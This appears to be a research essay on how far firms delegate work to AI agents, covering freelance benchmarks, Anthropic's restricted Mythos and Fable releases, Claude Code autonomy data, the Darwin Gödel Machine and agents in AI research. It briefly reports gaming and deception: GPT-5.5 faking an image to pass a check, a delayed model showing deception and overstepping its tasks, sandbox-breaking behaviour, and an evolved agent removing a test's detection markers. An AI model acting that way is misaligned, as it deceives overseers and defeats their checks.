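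This calculation leaves out two things that favor the freelancer. First, agents in 2025 tended to succeed at the cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of all projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total fees. Second, somebody has to find the acceptable results among the bad ones. This took the evaluators 11 minutes on average, and they could compare the results with a professional's finished version, which a firm that has delegated the project would not have.

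Leaving the check to another AI would be risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its verdicts on earlier models matched human verdicts overall. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. A firm that relied on such a judge would think its delegation ceiling was almost three times higher than it was.

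Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained. The index excludes work that requires talking with the client or cooperating in a team, and Brand and Burnham add that its tasks come without a company's policies, strategy and half-finished files. If models score highly, they expect jobs to shift toward planning and checking before AI replaces whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

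However, firms did delegate large tasks to the new generation. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company can run the changed program to see whether it still works. A firm may be willing to delegate nearly all of one task but at most a small part of another that is equally long.

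### Who received Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations could use it to secure their own systems through a program named Project Glasswing. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Meanwhile, German banks were consulting authorities and security experts about the risks.

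Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public release followed this restricted one less than three months later. On June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to members of Glasswing. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers examine each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers effectively had the full model.

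Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this happened after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, while Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organizations.

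The November release kept both versions, Fable and Mythos. Fable 5.2 blocks most requests for biology research and requests for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. Organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for such work, and business customers outside that program can use it through a product that scans their code, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

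Restricted access, unlike a general release, creates differences between firms. Suppose two security firms are equally willing to delegate, and Anthropic admits only one to its program. That firm can have Mythos write the code that demonstrates a flaw. The other can buy Fable, but when it asks for this work, an older model will answer. Their supplier's decision has given the two firms different delegation ceilings. If the firm with access grows faster, selection favors access to the model rather than willingness to delegate.

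Unequal access to a model shifts market shares more the longer it lasts. In the worked example, with periods of one year, if only one of two equally large groups of firms gets the model that allows 70% delegation, that group grows by 70% a year and the other by 40%. The favored group has 51% of the industry after three months and 64% after three years. A lead like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would therefore have changed market shares little through growth alone, even under the example's generous assumptions.

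Cybersecurity is an exception, because a company that finds its own flaws a few weeks before attackers do may avoid a disaster. Access to the models did not make the work automatic, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that success may depend more on how well people direct the models and check their findings than on fully autonomous hacking.

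Developers get access to new models first. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company had three models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic can use such models in its own work, including developing their successors, while its customers compete using older ones.

### What happens when one developer holds a model back

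OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay was short.

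Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted these steps, and smaller-scale research continues.

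In a December response to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, one developer's caution barely slows their arrival. But the estimate concerns the training delay, and the pause on releases affects delegation more directly. Until the pause ends, Anthropic's customers have only its current models, even if the company has trained newer ones.

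Its effect on the wider market depends on what rivals can offer. In cybersecurity, they caught up quickly. Axios reported in May, about a month after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, that outside tests showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. However, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found it mixed, with a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

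The suspension in June is a clearer case of a restriction that removed little capability. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with published weights. All the models it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was not uniquely dangerous, but its comparison did use the findings that led to the export controls.

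Models with published weights also limit what any pause can achieve, since the best are only months behind the leading models. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on an index of general capability in the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In a small test of programming tasks by Kryukov and Petrov (2026), it matched Fable 5's success rate of 90%. Fable 5.1, released a day earlier, scored 92%. If Anthropic had withheld Fable, a firm that does only this kind of programming would have lost little.

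Releasing a model may also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers. Fable's classifiers are meant to block this practice, called distillation. A White House adviser said that the makers of Kimi K3 had distilled Fable 5. Experts replied that Fable had been on sale for only a few weeks, which was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Either way, outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, so withholding one may delay imitators as well as customers' access.

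In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects. The next best model, also from Anthropic, scored 21.3%, and the best listed model from a rival, GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.8%. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2, the best available model could therefore have completed only about half as many of these projects, at least until a competitor released something similar.

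## Claude Code, October 2025 to January 2026: autonomy that grew between releases

In late 2025, the longest stretches of work that people let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do on its own grew steadily for about three months, with no visible jumps when new models came out. If people always delegated as much as the available models allowed, delegation would have jumped with each release and then leveled off.

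Claude Code is a scaffold that lets a Claude model read and edit a project's files and run commands. At the time, it asked by default for the user's approval before each action.

### What Anthropic measured

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and in agents built by customers. Anthropic could see only single actions in customers' agents, such as one file edit, and could not join them into longer tasks. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, so its findings about growing autonomy apply mainly to programming.

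A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A model can finish the same work in a shorter turn if it is faster or divides the work among several agents. Turns get longer when tasks are more ambitious, but also when the agent has to wait. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code data from companies, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

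Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

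Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause of the longer turns, because otherwise the curve should have jumped at each launch. Frequent users may have come to trust the tool and tried more ambitious tasks, and Anthropic was also improving the software around the model. The company concluded that there was a significant deployment overhang, meaning its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

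### Other explanations for the smooth curve

The curve is a seven-day average, which spreads a sudden jump over a week but can't turn it into a three-month climb. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. If users switched to these models at different times, the curve could have risen smoothly even if each user changed habits abruptly.

At least one well-known programmer abruptly changed how he worked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left about 20% of his coding to agents in November 2025 and about 80% in December, according to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*. He thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around December. The people who give Claude the longest tasks are probably among the first to try a new model, so slow switching explains less of the growth in the longest turns than it would of growth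 in typical use.

Changes in the mix of users also affect the 99.9th percentile, which fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers doubled the number of turns but never ran long ones, the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th, so the figure would fall even if established users changed nothing. Anthropic suggests that this kind of dilution and a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks both contributed to the decline. The user base also grew rapidly during the autumn, so the rise in that period may understate how much established users changed.

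Later data show more of a release effect. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes the end of Anthropic's chart as a rebound that came with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Jellyfish Research separated the longest turns by model in the spring of 2026. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, so the release had little lasting effect on this measure. Jellyfish Research thinks the temporary rise came from users exploring what the new model could do. The first people to adopt it may also have been the heaviest users, whose long turns made up a smaller share of the data once others switched.

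The figures on automatic approval have a similar weakness. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust an agent from the start. Many would also have been using a newer model by their 750th session than in their first.

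Better models would explain the data from Anthropic's own staff at least as well as an overhang would, meaning a gap between what users delegate and what the model can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released several models in those months. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, its users may intervene less even if they were already delegating as much as the previous model could handle.

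A comparison with capability tests doesn't settle the matter either. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because the first is the time a person would need and the second is the time Claude ran.

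### Different uses of the same models

Better evidence of an overhang comes from comparing groups that have similar models but use them differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Claude Code, among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own workers. The figures below are from the weeks before June 11, 2026. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, for a recurring kind of task.

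| Measure | Personal accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on access to the right files, management, workers' skills and who reviews the results, as well as on what a model can do. If only the model's abilities mattered, usage would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI is an unusually favorable setting, since its workers know the technology well, face no limits on use and may have models that customers do not. Even so, the gap between groups is large.

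The differences inside OpenAI are more informative, because for months people in the same company used the same agent very differently. In January 2026, its engineers already did more than half of their AI work through Codex, while the legal and recruiting departments barely used it. The share of those departments' AI work done through Codex rose to about 20% by early April and then to about 75% within a month. The rise coincided with an internal campaign that included training sessions, but OpenAI's tools were also improving, so the campaign was not the only possible cause.

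People outside OpenAI also began asking Codex for much larger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take a skilled person. The share of people with personal accounts who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These figures measure what people asked for, not whether Codex succeeded. OpenAI's own summary of the research links the shift to Codex's improving ability to work independently, so part of the increase probably reflects a rise in what Codex could do.

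Some of the variation in autonomy between users of the same model comes from what they know rather than how much they trust it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with twelve for an expert. After adjustment for model family, month, occupation and the kind and value of the work, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment.

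A novice could not close this gap just by trusting Claude more. Only 15% of novices' sessions ended in success that Anthropic could verify from evidence such as passed tests, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Someone who cannot give precise instructions or recognize a bad result can delegate less to the same model. Capability that looks unused may therefore be available only to people who know the work, or to firms that train them.

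A developer can also change how much people delegate by changing a default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with those requests turned off. On August 14, 2026, it changed the default for new sessions on several plans to a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, checks each action. As a result, many customers stopped approving individual actions. The change did not require a new Claude model, but it did depend on AI good enough to do the checking. Most of those customers had probably been approving actions out of habit already.

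These examples all concern programming or a company that makes AI. Code is unusually easy to check, whereas a law firm may need a senior lawyer to find the flaw in a brief. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents as programmers have, and says the effort of checking results could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine or finance. An overhang in such a field could last longer, or it may be smaller than capability tests suggest because checking the work takes almost as much effort as doing it.

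### What would happen if progress stopped

If an overhang exists, delegation could keep growing for a while even if developers released nothing more. In 2025, people disagreed about how far it would go. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken argued that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed, arguing that existing algorithms would suffice with enough of the right data, and that the data would cost little compared with white-collar salaries.

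Bricken and Douglas supposed that algorithms would stop improving but that companies would keep collecting examples of office work and training models on them, so competition would still have new models to select from. Their argument does not show that the models of 2025 could have automated white-collar work if developers had released no newer ones.

The podcast's host, Patel (2025), thought that even continued data collection would not be enough. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. A model may pick up his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends, whereas a human editor improves by noticing mistakes and learning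 what the audience likes.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played. He argues that nobody would learn the instrument that way, however good the notes became. He accepts that AI would automate many tasks, but not that it could replace the employees who do them. His forecast conflicts less with Bricken's than it first appears, because Bricken was talking about tasks. They differ over whether firms could combine automated tasks into whole jobs without a worker who remembers how things are done.

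In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that firms would build their work around what the models can do, rather than give up when a model does not fit a job designed for a person. For example, Patel could supply a collection of his past edits at the start of each session, and programmers could record in the code itself why they made a change. Mowshowitz points out that employers spend years training people, but few put as much effort into adapting an AI model, partly because a better one will soon replace it. If progress stalled, that effort would become more worthwhile.

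This last point implies that frequent releases can hold delegation back as well as advance it. A law firm that expects a much better model next year has little reason to spend heavily on adapting this year's to its files and procedures. If it expected no better model, it might pay for that work and then delegate more to the current one. The history of electric power, which Johnston and colleagues recall, partly supports this argument. Many factories first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came when they installed smaller motors and reorganized production around them, a change that took decades to spread.

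Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes a position between the two. He thinks additional training could have solved Patel's podcasting problems, and that for many useful tasks learning on the job isn't the main limit. But he doubts that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

Later results on the Remote Labor Index fit Greenblatt's view fairly well. Four months after Patel's essay, the best agents could not complete most of the index's freelance projects, even allowing for better scaffolds, which supports Patel's doubts about how much the models of the time could automate. But each project came with its own brief and files, so not remembering previous jobs cannot explain most of the failures. A year later, the best model completed 41.3% of the projects, although it still started each one afresh. The models had improved greatly without the kind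 of learning whose absence Patel considered the main obstacle.

Patel's argument may still hold for whole jobs, which depend more on accumulated knowledge of an employer and its customers. The share of active Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% in early March 2026 to 26.6% in June, which suggests that users of coding agents find written instructions worth keeping. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still maintained that AI systems limited to writing notes between sessions could not do whole jobs as well as people. Anthropic's data are consistent with this, since people still made about 70% of the decisions about what Claude Code should do, though only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Neither finding directly tests his estimate of employment, because developers never stopped releasing models.

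The dispute is about the ceiling on delegation, but the usage data mostly show how fast people approach it. Suppose a firm delegates 40% of its decisions when a new model raises its ceiling to 70%. As staff learn to use the model and managers loosen their checks, delegation rises by two percentage points a month, reaching the ceiling after 15 months. Without another release, it levels off there. If another release raises the ceiling to 80% before then, delegation keeps rising past 70% at the same rate, with no jump on the release date.

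A smooth rise like the one in Claude Code is therefore compatible with a ceiling that moves only when developers release new models. Training, trust and product design can explain why the firm moves by two points a month rather than one or ten, but not why its limit is 70%. Because the firm would still be rising toward that limit, a pause in releases might have no visible effect on its delegation for more than a year.

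## The Darwin Gödel Machine: improving an agent without changing its model

Claude Code's users got more out of the same models partly by learning how to work with them. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for better ways to use a model. It repeatedly rewrites a programming agent's scaffold while the weights of the model inside it stay fixed. A run of about two weeks raised the agent's success rate on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%.

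The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change and keeps many variants, much as in evolution.

### How the system rewrites itself

The starting agent was a short Python program through which a language model could run commands and view or overwrite files. The model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system makes one new agent in five steps:

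1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code. The result is its child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best children attempt a further 140.
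5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half of the new agents met this condition.

The choice of a parent is partly random. If an agent solves a share a of its test tasks and already has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it loses that advantage. The system can therefore return to a neglected design long after a better one has appeared.

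### What the rewriting achieved

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes to the code solve them. Polyglot has smaller tasks in six programming languages. In the Polyglot runs, Claude still rewrote the agents, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks. To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions:

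| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On all of Polyglot, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, and the starting agent solved 14.2%. The best agent's 38% score on the subset was probably due in part to luck or to overfitting to the 50 tasks that guided the search.

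In one version, the starting agent made all the changes without getting better at making them, and the SWE-bench score still rose to 39%. So 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on agents becoming better at rewriting themselves. This version's gains came early and then tapered off. In another version, which kept no archive, one bad change handicapped every later agent, and the score barely rose.

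The full system was still improving late in its run. In round 56, it produced an agent that scored worse than its parent, but a later agent from the same line outperformed all its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving after round 80.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The starting agent had to overwrite a whole file to alter one line, but its descendants could view selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. They also began to reject empty solutions and try again, and later to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The model's weights, the rules for choosing parents and the tests stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version of the system could retrain the model too, and the coding-tool company Cursor has since retrained a model with data from its users.

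Human programmers had already found many of these improvements. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run, which cost an estimated $22,000, therefore automated about as much progress as people had made by hand.

### The same agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent, without adapting either:

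| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

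On SWE-bench, the evolved agent raised the scores of all three models, but by only 10 points for o3-mini, compared with 40.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 did no better than the model it replaced when both ran in the starting agent, but 9.5 points better when both ran in the evolved one. A firm using the starting agent could have bought the new model, seen no benefit and wrongly concluded that its delegation ceiling had not risen.

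The gains hardly transferred on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a difference of about one point could easily be noise. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of rewriting. Both models were already on sale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the older one.

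### Gains from scaffolds and gains from models in 2026

The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. Later studies compared scaffolds that people actually use. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in each of three scaffolds, or harnesses, and reran unchanged combinations because an agent's results vary by chance. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested three models with published weights in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results on SWE-bench.

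| Comparison | Same model, different scaffold | Same scaffold, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han: share of 45 hard tasks with a changed outcome | 13% | 26% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited by Liu and Han: gap between best and worst | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Dan and colleagues: share of the variance in success | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion*: examples of gains | 15.6 points (GPT-4o) | 24.2 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4) |

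Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the scaffold in every row. In Liu and Han's tests, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold also changed 13% of the outcomes, so changing the scaffold had no more effect than chance. The scaffold did matter for some pairs of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model, partly because it did not resume answers that had reached a length limit, but led another scaffold by 14 points with a different model.

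However, the gap between Liu and Han's seven models is wider than it would be between generations alone, because they included small, cheap models as well as Claude Opus 5.5. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved on average only one more task out of 45 than its predecessor, Opus 5. A single release can add as little as a new scaffold does, at least on a benchmark where both models already solve most of the tasks.

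Liu and Han also ran Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from September 2025. It solved 34 of the 45 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in a version a year newer. A year of work on the scaffold made almost no difference to what this model could solve, although Anthropic may have done much of that work for other purposes, such as convenience or safety.

Other results give scaffolds a larger role. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time, too few to hold the long tasks in full. A scaffold that shortened old results and responded to stalled work raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same scaffold, unadjusted, also helped three other models. *Position* (2026), an essay on coding benchmarks, cites differences of 20 points or more between scaffolds that all used Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Those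 differences are about as large as the ones between model generations.

Lewis's result suggests that a scaffold matters most when it compensates for a specific weakness, such as a short memory. Large differences on public rankings are harder to interpret. Liu and Han note that most come from single runs. A scaffold can also score poorly because it isn't fully connected to the benchmark. In one study they mention, a scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once the connection was complete.

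### Whether the model sets a ceiling

If the model caps an agent's score, separate searches with the same model should reach similar scores, and a better model should raise them. The SWE-bench results fit this fairly well. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the developers of OpenHands both reached about 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evolved agent reached 59.5% with Claude 3.7. Zhang and colleagues also describe the underlying model as a limit on their system. The model can limit the search too, because it writes the changes and may miss a scaffold that would have helped.

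In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents also rewrite the part of the system that proposes improvements. With the same model settings and 80 rounds, this more flexible search raised the score on all of Polyglot from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. The new system also worked outside programming. Its accuracy in predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an agent designed by people. But part of this gain came from fixing the format of the answers, which was the only reason the first agent scored zero. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

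A search can also stop because the money runs out or because the benchmark has few solvable tasks left. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Every system tested earlier had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions were later corrected. After the corrections, all the leading systems solved 15, so the faulty instructions had made the models look less capable than they were. The best systems solve about 99% of the tasks on the corrected benchmark, so a better scaffold could hardly raise the score.

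*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) leaves more room for scaffolds to improve results. It tests agents on 58 chains of coding tasks. In a simple scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 chains and Kimi K3 completed 30, and none of the alternative scaffolds raised any model's success rate. This is better evidence for a limit in the model, though it covers only existing scaffolds. Before Zhang and colleagues ran their system, someone who had tried only the starting agent might have thought 20% was the most Claude 3.5 Sonnet could achieve. The studies show that work on scaffolds has diminishing returns, at least in programming, but they cannot establish how much a scaffold that nobody has built would add.

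### Variation that firms make for themselves

Competition therefore selects from more variants than the released models alone, and tool makers add new ones quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Tool makers don't need an AI developer's approval for these changes, so a developer that controls its model releases doesn't fully control variation, even if it keeps the weights secret.

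More variants do not necessarily produce better ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one of these agents, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 programming tasks. The success rate moved between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, while token use per task rose by over 70%. Each release built on the previous one, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. The project's automatic checks had missed every harmful change that the researchers traced, so there was little selection for task success among the many variants.

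A firm that wants to run such a search needs a good test. A law firm could generate hundreds of scaffolds for planning trials, but would have no quick way to tell which one wins cases. Agents can also cheat on a poor test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for stopping the model from inventing the results of tools it had never used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

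A new scaffold can raise the delegation ceiling without solving more tasks if it makes the work cheaper. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that scaffolds running the same model differed by at most 8 points in success rate but by a factor of up to 40 in tokens used per solved task. With one of Liu and Han's models, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A firm that pays per token may find some tasks worth delegating only in the cheaper scaffold.

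A private scaffold, like restricted access to a model, can let one firm reach a higher level of performance than its rivals can. A firm that spends $22,000 on a search can keep the result to itself. Its lead may not last, since Zhang and colleagues note that newer models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. The next model release could give competitors much of the same ability without the search.

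## AI research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic: models that help make their successors

In the worked example, a better model simply appeared and raised the delegation ceiling. Real models come from competing developers, and a model's sales help determine how much its developer can spend on the next one. Developers also use their current models to do part of the research. If competition helps produce new models as well as select among them, their release is not independent of competition, which weakens the reply to the competition argument.

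Money is the oldest of these connections. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was trying to regain ground from Anthropic among business customers. Anthropic was gaining market share ahead of an expected stock market listing. He added that investors' confidence in AI depends heavily on the promise of agents that work around the clock. A developer with a popular model can raise more money, buy more computing power and run more experiments. It also learns from customers' requests where the model fails.

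AI models now do some of the work of building their successors. A successful car company, like any successful manufacturer, can spend its profits on research, but its cars do not help to design next year's cars.

### How much of the research agents do

In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of its use of coding agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

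Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those environments shape what a new model learns, so agents were still weak at work that greatly affects their successors.

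To make such estimates, OpenAI has an AI classifier examine researchers' sessions with agents and judge whether each task succeeded. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI's September account left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate would be lower than reported if those tasks failed more often than the rest. Naam notes that OpenAI updated the method for the November figures.

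Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even with an unchanged model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the increase. The success rate could also understate the models' improvement if researchers gave better models harder work.

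A 46% success rate is far from reliable. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. But a failed attempt may waste little more than computing power, and OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

People still had most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

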